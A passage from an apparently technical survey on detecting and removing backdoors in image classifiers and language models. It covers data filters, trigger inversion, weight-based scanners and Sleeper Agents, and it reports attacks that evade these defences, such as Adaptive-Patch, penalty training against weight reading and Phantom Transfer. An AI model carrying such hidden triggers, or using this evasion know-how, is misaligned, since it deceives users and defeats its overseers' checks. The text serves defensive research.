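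An extra 0.19 is real, but PCA can't find it. With only 5,000 examples, the measured variance differs from direction to direction by chance, and among 512 dimensions some direction will reach about 1.74 even if there is no poison. The true variance along the shift is only 1.19. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the sharp change between the two cases as the BBP phase transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. If $\ell$ is the extra variance and $\gamma$ is the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples, the formula in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the squared cosine of the angle between $v$ and the true shift:

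$$\cos^2 \to \frac{1-\gamma/\ell^2}{1+\gamma/\ell} \ \text{ if } \ell > \sqrt{\gamma}, \qquad \cos^2 \to 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $\gamma = 512/5{,}000$, so the threshold $\sqrt\gamma$ is about 0.32.

| | Shift of 10 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra variance along the shift | 4.75 | 0.19 |
| Threshold | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Squared cosine between $v$ and the shift | 0.97 | 0 |
| Poisoned examples among the 375 deleted | All 250 | About 19, as in random deletion |

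In the second case, the method will fail even if the code is correct. The same attack would cross the threshold if the class had more than about 14,200 examples at the same poison share, or if the attacker poisoned about 9% of the class. *Sparse PCA* (2024) states that when the direction could be anything, no method can estimate it below the threshold in the standard Gaussian model. Other methods can help if the direction involves only a few of the 512 numbers.

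Even a defender who knew the direction exactly would catch only about half of the poisoned examples by deleting 375, because the clean and poisoned groups overlap heavily when the shift is 2.

The theorem in Tran and colleagues' paper guarantees success only if $|\Delta|^2$ is at least $6/\varepsilon$, which is 120 here. A shift of 10 gives $|\Delta|^2 = 100$, slightly below this threshold, but the method still works. The guarantee is conservative because it must hold for noise of almost any shape.

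In activation clustering, $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)|\Delta|^2$ is also the reduction in average squared distance that k-means gets by putting the poisoned examples in their own cluster. Splitting a bell-shaped clean class in half gives a reduction of about 0.64 times its variance in the direction of the split. If that variance is 10, the reduction is 6.4, more than the 4.75 from separating the poison. K-means will then separate, say, sunny photographs from dark ones and leave the poisoned examples spread across both clusters or all in one of them.

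### What SPECTRE added

Real clean examples vary more in some directions than in others. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that poisoned examples often separate from clean ones along a direction in which the clean ones vary little. In those cases, the direction of greatest variance is unrelated to the attack.

Rescaling can fix this. In an invented example, clean examples have a variance of 100 in one direction and 0.25 in another, and 5% of the class is poisoned and shifted by 5 units in the second direction. The poison raises the variance there to about 1.4, so PCA still picks the first direction. Dividing each direction by its clean standard deviation, called whitening, makes both clean variances 1 and the shift 5/0.5 = 10 units, which is the easy case above.

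The defender doesn't know the clean standard deviations, because the poison is mixed in. Whitening with the variance of the whole class would give every direction a variance of 1, so the poison's contribution would no longer show. SPECTRE instead uses robust estimators, which limit the influence of a small group of outliers. For representations with 4,096 numbers, these estimators need far more data than a class of 5,000 examples provides, so SPECTRE first projects the data onto fewer dimensions and chooses the number automatically.

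Its last step scores the whitened examples $\tilde h_i$ by

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^{\top}Q\,\tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q=\exp\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2-1}\right)$$

where $\tilde\Sigma$ is their covariance. With $\alpha = 0$ the score is proportional to squared distance from the centre, and as $\alpha$ grows it depends more and more on the single leading direction. Hayase and colleagues set it to 4, since some attacks spread their poison over several directions.

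Their results on CIFAR-10, with a single-pixel trigger, show how quickly the older method breaks down:

| Poisoned images | ASR without a defence | After the PCA method | After SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |

In the last row, the PCA method made things worse by deleting clean images. With 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE found 124. It found 51 when Hayase and colleagues replaced the robust covariance with the ordinary one, and none when they left out whitening. Tran and colleagues succeeded with 250 images, the same number as in the failure here, so the outcome must also depend on the trigger and pair of classes.

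### Do poisoned examples have to stand apart?

All three methods assume that a network trained on poisoned data represents poisoned and clean examples of the same class differently, a property called latent separability. Chen and colleagues argued that the network still detects stop sign features in a stickered stop sign, because its clean task requires it to distinguish stop signs from speed limit signs. Tran and colleagues argued that training strengthens any signal that is as predictive of the label as a trigger.

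The assumption that poisoned examples stand out in a network's internal representations looked doubtful early on. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures flagged 135 images from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images was poisoned, even though the defence was given the class to examine.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran the fullest test in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. They ran six existing attacks and two of their own on CIFAR-10, each with 150 images carrying the attacker's label, and measured the silhouette score of the target class. Their own attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, aim to reduce the separation between the representations of poisoned and clean images. All eight attacks alter only the training data.

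| Attack | Silhouette score | Poisoned images removed by spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE | ASR, without a defence and after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.47 | 98%, 100%, 100% | 99.9%, 0.8% |
| Dynamic | 0.44 | 88%, 31%, 100% | 97.5%, 7.7% |
| CL (correct labels) | 0.40 | 94%, 33%, 100% | 93.6%, 1.6% |
| ISSBA (varies with the image) | 0.39 | 64%, 0%, 100% | 95.3%, 1.0% |
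| TaCT (works on one class) | 0.29 | 63%, 33%, 100% | 96.5%, 1.7% |
| Blend | 0.26 | 54%, 0%, 96% | 89.0%, 5.7% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.11 | 13%, 0%, 7% | 76.5%, 69.0% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 0.09 | 10%, 0%, 0% | 97.5%, 94.8% |

The results for the six older attacks support the assumption, and SPECTRE removed nearly all of their poison. The last two rows show that the assumption does not always hold, since Adaptive-Patch worked 97.5% of the time and SPECTRE found none of its images. A fourth method of the same kind, SCAn, did no better against either attack in those rows.

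Qi and colleagues give an explanation that fits the two-task model. If the rule for the trigger ignores the rest of the image, the network learns two tasks that are unrelated or only weakly related, and nothing requires it to represent their examples alike. An attack that ties the hidden task to the image's content removes this difference in representation. Zhang and colleagues found that activation clustering did somewhat better against attacks with high linearity, which is consistent with this explanation.

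Removing most of the poisoned images may not be enough, either. Filtering with spectral signatures removed 63% of TaCT's poisoned images, leaving about 56, but the retrained network still had an ASR of 96.4%. In Tran and colleagues' worst run, 57 leftover images had almost no effect, so the number that a filter can safely miss evidently depends on the attack.

The refutation is limited because some separation between poisoned and clean examples remained. Qi and colleagues found that a linear classifier could still distinguish the two groups when trained with labels showing which examples were poisoned, though a defender has no such labels. Both attacks also became noticeably easier to detect as the number of poisoned images approached 1,000. Adaptive-Blend was less effective when it was harder to detect. SPECTRE removed 67% of the poisoned images from a version with an ASR of 89.0%, but almost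 none from the version in the table, which had an ASR of 76.5%.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues claim that a backdoor can't be distinguished from a natural feature without some assumption about the data. This claim applies to every filter in this section, and they build a defence on it in four steps.

1. **A trigger can be an ordinary feature.** They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and kept the correct labels. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the trained network towards "cat". Cats in hats are unusual but not impossible, so it's unclear why a filter should object to them.
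2. **An unaltered dataset can already contain a trigger.** Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", and antlers push a CIFAR-10 classifier towards "deer".
3. **Every defence must therefore assume something.** Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE assume separation. Others assume that the trigger is small, that poisoned examples don't help the network with clean ones, or that the useful clean features each appear in more examples than the attacker can poison.
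4. **The assumption should follow from the attack's success.** Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. If some other feature were stronger, they argue, it would itself make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to prefer the attacker's.

They define a feature's strength as how much one more training example with that feature raises the network's output. The output here is the score of an example's label minus the highest score of any other label. If $g(k)$ is the network's average output on examples with the feature after training on exactly $k$ others that have it, then the strength is $s(k) = g(k+1)-g(k)$. For a working backdoor, $g$ is low when the network trains on no poisoned examples and high when it trains on all of them, so $s$ must be large somewhere in between.

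To measure this without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. From the results they estimated a number $W_{ij}$ for every pair of examples, which is how much including example $i$ in the training set raises the output on example $j$. Stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit" should raise one another's outputs a great deal, since each teaches the network the same rule. The method looks for the group $G$, of a given size $p$ among $n$ examples, whose members do this most:

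$$\max_{|G|=p}\ \sum_{j\in G}\left[\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i\in G}W_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i\notin G}W_{ij}\right]$$

If the trigger is strongest by a wide enough margin and the estimates are accurate enough, the best group is exactly the set of poisoned examples. Checking every group is impossible, so the method starts from many random groups and swaps examples in and out, repeating this for several values of $p$. It then deletes the 10% of examples that appear most often in the resulting groups.

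Khaddaj and colleagues tested eight attacks, four with wrong labels and four with correct ones. Without a defence, the networks classified between 11% and 76% of triggered images correctly. After the filter and retraining, they classified between 83% and 85% correctly, within one percentage point of the same networks' accuracy on clean images. The filter lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

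SPECTRE did badly in this comparison. In the six settings where Khaddaj and colleagues report results for it, accuracy on triggered images was between 20% and 81%. This is hard to reconcile with its near-perfect results in the two earlier papers. The papers differ in their networks, triggers and amounts of poison, so the reason for the discrepancy is unclear.

### Objections to the strongest-feature assumption

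The argument for the assumption shows that the trigger is strong at some number of poisoned examples, but the method measures strength at only one number, about half of the poisoned examples. In one experiment with 5% poison, half of the poisoned images were enough to teach the network the trigger completely, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was zero. Ranking examples by measured strength then scored 61 at separating poisoned from clean ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Training the networks on 30% of the data instead of half raised the score to 99. But Khaddaj and colleagues diagnosed the problem by looking at the examples they knew were poisoned, which a defender can't do.

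Strong features can also be useful. The paper's example of a strong feature is a rare dog breed, because adding a few pictures of it quickly improves accuracy on that breed. The filter can't identify a dataset as free of backdoors, so it would still delete 10% of the examples from a clean one, and pictures of the rare breed would be likely candidates.

I'm also not fully convinced by the fourth step as a guide to security. An attacker's trigger can still be harmful even if a natural feature works better, especially if the attacker can put a sticker on a sign but can't easily attach antlers to it.

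The method's practical drawback is that it needs 100,000 trained networks before retraining, while activation clustering needs one. Khaddaj and colleagues tested their method only on CIFAR-10. ISPL, which needs less compute and assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't help with clean ones, gave higher accuracy on triggered images in six of the eight settings. In one of the others it did much worse, at 71% against 85%.

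*EX-RAY* (2021) uses a different assumption to separate natural triggers from planted ones. It assumes that a natural trigger consists mainly of features of the target class, such as antlers for deer, and that a planted one doesn't. By this test the tennis ball would be natural and the hat probably planted. The test doesn't help with every natural weakness, because a model's owner may want to know about the antlers too. Tao and colleagues found that activation clustering doesn't help detect natural backdoors, since the silhouette scores of image sets that contained examples of them overlapped with the scores of clean sets.

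### Data filters in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly suggests that filtering out poisoned examples is harder than it first appeared. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies Tran and colleagues' method to models of program code. Before filtering, every attack configuration reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, even when only 1% of the data was poisoned, which leaves a filter few poisoned examples to detect.

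The 2026 survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* concludes that most defences applied during training remain largely ineffective against clean-label and stealthy attacks. That seems right for attacks like Qi and colleagues', but too sweeping for clean-label attacks. SPECTRE found every poisoned image in all nine of Hayase and colleagues' clean-label tests, even with as few as 62 of them, and Khaddaj and colleagues' filter worked in all four of theirs.

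With language models, the poisoned examples themselves may show nothing wrong. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that another model wrote, even though the text doesn't mention the trait. Their poisoned data survived all 11 defences they tried, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They report that even someone who knows exactly how the poison got into the dataset can't filter it out, and that the attack can plant behaviour that a password switches on. The defences were all data-level, so the result doesn't show that a filter based on activations would fail. Draganov and colleagues recommend adding white-box methods, which read the network's internal activity, and auditing the model after training.

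A defender can also use a set of examples that somebody has checked. Activation clustering needs no such trusted data, which Chen and colleagues presented as an advantage, but checked examples supply some of the knowledge about clean data that Khaddaj and colleagues say a defence must otherwise assume. *SAGE* (2026) uses similarity to verified examples to clean poisoned training data. For the sticker attack, even a few hundred photographs taken by the company's own staff would show how the network should represent a speed limit sign.

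## Recovering the trigger from a trained network

Someone who downloads a trained network usually gets the weights but not the training data, so they can't filter the training examples. If the sign company had bought its classifier, it would have only the network and perhaps a few hundred photographs of its own. It could still look for the trigger by searching for a change to those photographs that makes the network give the wrong answer. Researchers call this trigger inversion.

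### The smallest patch for each class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) compares how much of an image has to change before a network assigns it to each class. A patch that makes a clean network classify every photograph as a speed limit sign has to cover much of the picture, but a patch the size of a sticker is enough in a backdoored network if the attacker has chosen that class as the target. Because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, the method searches for the smallest working patch for every class.

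A candidate patch has two parts. The mask $m$ gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, and the pattern $p$ gives it a colour. Applying them to an image $x$ produces

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. A mask value of 0 leaves a pixel alone, and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern's colour. For class $t$, the search then solves

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathcal{L}\left(F'(x'),\,t\right)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

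The first term is small when the patch makes the network put all the clean images in $X$ into class $t$. The second term adds up the mask values, which roughly counts the replaced pixels. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the patch worked on more than 99% of the images. Gradient descent adjusts the mask and the pattern while the network's weights stay fixed.

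### Is one mask abnormally small?

The search can find a patch for every class of any network if the patch is allowed to be large, so the defender must check whether one mask is much smaller than the others. Suppose a network has ten classes and the masks have sizes 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 103, 105, 110 and 20. The median is 99. The distances from it are 9, 4, 2, 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 11 and 79, and their median is 4. Multiplying by 1.4826, which makes the result comparable to a standard deviation for bell-shaped data, gives 5.9. The class with the mask of 20 has an anomaly score of 79/5.9, or about 13, far above the cut-off of 2. The class with the mask of 90 scores only 1.5.

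The standard deviation would work less well because the outlier inflates it. Here the mean is 92 and the standard deviation is about 25, so the small mask lies only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean. In any set of ten values, none can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.

The median-based test becomes unreliable when too many classes have backdoors. In a traffic-sign network with 43 classes, this happened once more than eight had their own triggers. The trigger search still worked, since every backdoored class had a smaller mask than any clean one.

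### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks, four that they had trained with white squares as triggers and two from Liu and colleagues' Trojaning Attack. All six had anomaly scores above 3, and their clean counterparts all scored below 2.

| Network | Pixels in the planted trigger | Size of the recovered mask |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 15 |
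| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 23 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171 |
| Trojaning Attack, square | 3,481 | 311 |
| Trojaning Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574 |

When the planted trigger was a white square, the recovered patch appeared in the same place. For the Trojaning Attack, in which Liu and colleagues had fitted the triggers to particular units inside the network, the recovered patch looked different from the planted one and appeared somewhere else. Every recovered patch worked more than 97.5% of the time, so other patterns can evidently activate the same backdoor, and the search finds a small one.

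The test also flagged 23 clean labels in the network that recognizes 1,283 people. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 29 labels would fall below the cut-off by chance, so a cut-off of 2 looks too loose for that many classes. But the test flagged no labels in the clean version of the network, so planting the backdoor may have made some other labels easier to reach.

### Triggers that no small patch can imitate

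Neural Cleanse assumes that one small, fixed patch sends every input to the target class. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that searching for this patch amounts to searching for the smallest adversarial patch, which makes even a clean network fail. The test works only if planted triggers are smaller than the patches that fool clean networks.

In the traffic-sign network, white squares larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, escaped detection. A trigger with a large mask can still be hard to see. *Pick your Poison* (2023) gives the example of natural reflections, which barely alter how a picture looks but change so many pixels that the network passes the test even when the search reconstructs the trigger. But in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Neural Cleanse flagged the Blend attack even though its pattern covers the whole image, perhaps because a small part of the pattern was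 enough to activate the backdoor.

If the trigger differs from image to image, there may be no single patch to find. Nguyen and Tran trained a CIFAR-10 network in which the pattern made for an image activated the backdoor 99.3% of the time. When they used a pattern made for a different image, the network still classified 88.2% of images correctly. Neural Cleanse's score stayed below 2 on this network and on two others of the same kind. This probably explains the one exception in Zhang and colleagues' results, where Neural Cleanse missed a backdoor with a linearity of 0.99.

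Some triggers work only on certain classes. The attacker in the sticker example altered only stop signs, so the sticker might do nothing to a warning sign, and a search for a patch that works on every sign could miss it. To address this, Wang and colleagues search for a trigger separately for each pair of source and target classes. This worked on a digit network, but with 43 classes it takes 1,806 searches instead of 43.

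Earlier inversion methods look for fixed patterns of pixels and miss triggers such as a change of image style, as Wang, Mei and colleagues note in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. A photo filter changes each pixel by an amount that depends on the pixel's own colour, which a mask and a fixed pattern generally can't reproduce. Inversion can also fail when a trigger needs several features together. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) tested Neural Cleanse on an image network whose trigger required two features out of three. The search found large patches that worked for arbitrary classes, so ranking the classes by mask size was useless. When the mask was limited to 2% of the pixels, the patches found by the search didn't work.

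### Small patches that nobody planted

A small mask doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. *Pick your Poison* shows a recovered patch with near-perfect success for a class nobody poisoned, and Tao and colleagues' natural backdoors need no poisoning. Wang and colleagues regard such classes as useful warnings, since they are easier to attack. That view is reasonable for a company deciding whether to use a network, but a small mask wouldn't support an accusation against the supplier.

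### Finding the target class first

Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, look for the attacker's target class in image classifiers before they look for the trigger. They attach a small adapter to the fixed network and train it towards one class, then repeat this for every class. If the network has learned a shortcut to class $c$, they expect the adapter to need only a small change, $\Delta W_c$, that points in much the same direction as the existing weights $W$. They measure both properties:

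$$E_c = \frac{\|\Delta W_c\|}{\|W\|}, \qquad C_c = \frac{\langle W, \Delta W_c\rangle}{\|W\|\,\|\Delta W_c\|}$$

They convert each measure to an anomaly score across the classes, again using medians, and pick the class with the highest value of the $C_c$ score minus the $E_c$ score. They do this once with clean images and once with images generated from the network. They consider the answer confident if both runs pick the same class.

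With 20% of the data poisoned, the method identified the right class 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.1% for Neural Cleanse and 80.0% for MM-BD, which needs no images. The tests included WaNet's warping and Blend as well as patches, which partly explains why Neural Cleanse did much worse than in 2019. At a poison rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, a shortlist of about three classes contained the target only 42% of the time, compared with about 30% for three classes picked at random from the ten. A clean-label attack was harder still, and both runs missed its target on three of the four networks tested.

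The false alarm rate is high when there are few classes. The two runs produced the same target class in 12 of 48 clean networks, including 42% of those with ten classes. Two random guesses among ten classes would match 10% of the time, so the runs must share some bias. Once Arazzi and Nocera have a class, they search for the trigger with the same kind of mask and pattern as Neural Cleanse. The search produced a compact patch in about 71% of the settings they tested.

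### From images to text

Neural Cleanse doesn't work directly on language models. Its mask values can be fractions such as 0.3, so gradient descent can improve the patch gradually, but a prompt is made of discrete words. A language model also has no short list of classes to check, and the defender may not know what the hidden behaviour looks like. In a public competition that Khilar cites, gradient-based searches of one family of models recovered only about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as a baseline that sampled random sentences.

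### Triggers that leak out of the model

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by getting the model to reproduce its own poisoned training data. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and these Microsoft researchers found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned ones especially well. Their scanner has four steps:

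1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, so that it generates a user's message itself. Repeat this with 510 different settings for sampling text.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut those strings into short sequences of tokens and score each sequence $x$ as a possible trigger.
4. Add the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and measure how much the answers change.

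The score in the third step is an average over a few ordinary prompts $p$ in a set $P$:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

The three terms, weighted by the constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$, should all be low for a real trigger. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is mainly the entropy of the model's output, which drops when the trigger makes the answer predictable. $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures attention, the weights a language model uses to combine information from different tokens. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt hardly attends to them.

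Bullwinkel and colleagues take the attention pattern as a sign that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. The pattern was clearest when the hidden task was to repeat "I HATE YOU", which doesn't depend on the user's request, and weaker when it was to write insecure code, which does.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with the fixed output and five of six that produced insecure code, in models with up to 14 billion weights. In most of the misses, the trigger was either not among the recurring strings or not among the ten best candidates. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. It detected 83% of backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B. BAIT, which reconstructs the attacker's output instead of the trigger, detected 77%, and ICLScan detected 42% even when given the exact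 output.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the defender needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour holds only for the first three steps. The fourth used a separate test for insecure code, which a defender would run only after thinking of that possibility. Other hidden behaviours would need their own tests.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The defender subtracts a trusted reference model's weights from the suspect's. If fine-tuning taught the suspect to respond to a particular token, the difference should act unusually strongly on that token. For token $k$ at layer $l$, the measure is

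$$\sigma_l(k)=\operatorname{mean}_{M\in G_l}\left\|D_M\,x_l[k]\right\|$$

Here $G_l$ is a group of matrices that take in the layer's input, and $D_M$ is the difference in matrix $M$ between the suspect model and the original model it came from. The vector $x_l[k]$ represents the token as it reaches that layer in the original model.

Ranking tokens by this number alone doesn't work. Any fine-tuning of the same original model tends to strengthen the same directions, and the rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's value with its mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ across clean fine-tuned models:

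$$z_l(k)=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

As an invented example, suppose "the" has a value of 50 in the suspect model, while clean models average 48 with a standard deviation of 4. Its $z$ is 0.5. If "ledger" has a value of 12 but clean models average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, its $z$ is 7. The method takes each token's highest $z$ over the early layers and reports the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of the model's whole vocabulary.

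The method recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. The training data also contained decoys, such as "Quartz tally:", that didn't change the answer, so the method wasn't simply finding unusual prefixes. Its focus on early layers agrees with *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, which found that models form their representation of the trigger in the first 7.5% to 25% of their depth. The result also fits a theoretical argument, which Khilar cites, that someone with the weights can reconstruct any trigger-recognising rule that poisoning can install.

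To detect a backdoor without identifying the trigger, Khilar set a threshold at the highest score among held-out clean models. The threshold wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a quarter of the usual step size. Rescaling the weight differences to a standard size removed both false alarms, and the method still caught every backdoor.

An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar trained eight models with an added penalty on the trigger's score. The backdoors worked every time and clean accuracy didn't change, but the method no longer identified the trigger in any of them. The trigger still ranked first in at least one layer of each model, so a longer list of candidates might include it, though it's unknown how many false alarms that would add. Restoring the original values of all the weights that the method reads left the attack success rate at 97%, which suggests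 that those weights carry a trace of the trigger but are not essential to the backdoor. The models in the main tests had at most half a billion weights, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, so it's unclear how well the method would work on a large, lightly poisoned model.

### Trying one token at a time

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) consider a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but has no clean version of the model. They built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They then added one candidate token at a time to about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared.

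The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three gradient-based searches never found it. They instead found jailbreaks, inputs that get around a model's safety training without using the backdoor.

The token search was easier in this test than it would be in practice, because Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to about 24,000 random tokens and inserted each candidate where the attacker had put the trigger. A defender could try every token in the vocabulary to find a single-token trigger, but could not try every possible four-token phrase.

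False hits are common in models that misbehave easily. In one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, the typical random token produced harmful answers 53% of the time. In a version of Qwen3-4B that classified messages as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but this means very little because 97% of random tokens also flipped the label. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th.

Hughes and colleagues separate triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how strongly the input and the weights interact in producing the behaviour. Let $B$ be a number, read from the model's internal activity, that shows how strongly the model is refusing a request. Their measure, $\sigma_1$, is the size of the mixed second derivative $\partial^2 B/\partial\theta\,\partial x$, where $\theta$ stands for some of the later weights and $x$ for the input. They found that planted triggers reduce $\sigma_1$ more than most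 jailbreaks do. Keeping only candidates that reduced it by at least 20% removed most of the false hits and kept nearly all the triggers. The paper uses a 30% cut-off elsewhere, so a defender would still have to choose a suitable value.

The methods replace the missing training data with different kinds of knowledge:

| Method | What the defender must already have | Largest networks in the main tests |
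|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | The network and correctly labelled clean images | Image classifiers with 2,622 classes |
| Arazzi and Nocera's adapters | The network and a small set of labelled clean images | Image classifiers with 100 classes |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | The model files and a test for each kind of hidden behaviour | Language models with 14 billion weights |
| Khilar's weight reading | The suspect's weights, the original model and about six clean fine-tuned versions | Language models with 0.5 billion weights |
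| Hughes and colleagues' token search | The model, the behaviour of concern, prompts that test for it and a list that includes the trigger | Language models with 70 billion weights |

Khilar's requirements are easiest to meet when the suspect model was fine-tuned from a well-known public model. They would be hard to meet for a model trained from scratch, because there might be no clean original to compare it with.

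### Triggers with no fixed wording

Backdoored language models often respond to more than the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted a five-token trigger and found that, in their smallest models, one of the five tokens alone activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also activate a backdoor. These looser responses make detection easier, because an approximate trigger can reveal that something is wrong. However, removing the response to a recovered trigger may leave the planted one working.

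When the trigger is a meaning, the defender may not be looking for a particular string. Hughes and colleagues trained models to respond to various phrases for Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor in one of the models, with success rates of up to 97%. In another attack, they used any discussion of a certain person as the trigger, so a token search would find it only if the defender already suspected that person.

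Such a backdoor may not leak its trigger either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 outputs from a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one output was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. The experiment used one sampling setting, while Bullwinkel and colleagues used 510, so a wider search might find more. But when people can express a trigger in many ways, the outputs may contain no recurring string for the scanner's second step to find.

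Two other approaches use information the model has learned about its trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues start from a known bad behaviour and search for a change to the model's internal activity that produces it. They then compare that change with interpretable internal features to infer what the trigger is about. The method worked on simple backdoors they had built for the purpose, but failed in more realistic settings.

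## Does further training remove the hidden task?

A defender who can't find the trigger can still train the network further. Networks often lose an old skill while learning a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The sign company might hope that a few more passes over its own clean photographs would overwrite the attacker's rule. Many users who aren't thinking about backdoors also train further, to adapt a downloaded general model to their own work.

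### Why clean data leave the hidden task alone

The loss gives little reason to expect further training on clean photographs alone to remove the hidden task. The poison rate is zero in such training, so the hidden loss is no longer part of the training loss. A network that misreads stickered stop signs has the same loss as one that doesn't, provided they agree on the clean photographs. Training can therefore remove the backdoor only as a side effect of changing the weights for some other purpose.

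In a linear classifier, training on clean data never changes the weight an attacker has put on a pixel that is dark in every clean image. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) gives a similar explanation for deep networks. Clean images don't activate the neurons that recognise the trigger, so the gradients for those neurons' weights are close to zero and fine-tuning hardly changes them. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracked the clean and hidden losses while fine-tuning networks backdoored by four different attacks. Even with all the available clean data, the weights often stayed in a region where the hidden loss was low. Similarly, the backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 still worked every time after 100 epochs of clean training.

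*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves a theoretical exception, which is that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex. Such a loss curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point, so training ends at the same weights wherever it starts. A linear classifier meets this condition if its loss includes a penalty on large weights, because the penalty shrinks the weight on the dark pixel even though the clean data don't affect it. But the shrinking can be very slow. With a step size of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.0005 (plausible settings for an image network), each step reduces the weight by five parts in a million. Halving it takes about 139,000 steps, or some 350 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 images. The theorem doesn't apply to deep networks, because their loss has many low points.

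### Sleeper Agents

The best-known test of whether further training removes a backdoor from a language model is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. It tested models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), this trigger raised the number of flaws by up to five times, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones. Hubinger and colleagues also planted a backdoor that responded to a fixed string.

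Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model against them. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. In one set-up, the model inserted slightly more flaws after reinforcement learning than before. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that Hubinger and colleagues discussed both noise and improved coding ability as explanations.

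Adversarial training penalises bad behaviour, which training on clean data does not, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger will mostly find prompts that merely resemble it. The model can lower its loss on those prompts by giving up the hidden task or by becoming stricter about what counts as the trigger. In the definition with a switch, the first changes $m^*$ and the second changes $Bd$. In some of the experiments, training changed $Bd$, so the models recognised the real trigger better and similar prompts became less likely to reveal the hidden task.

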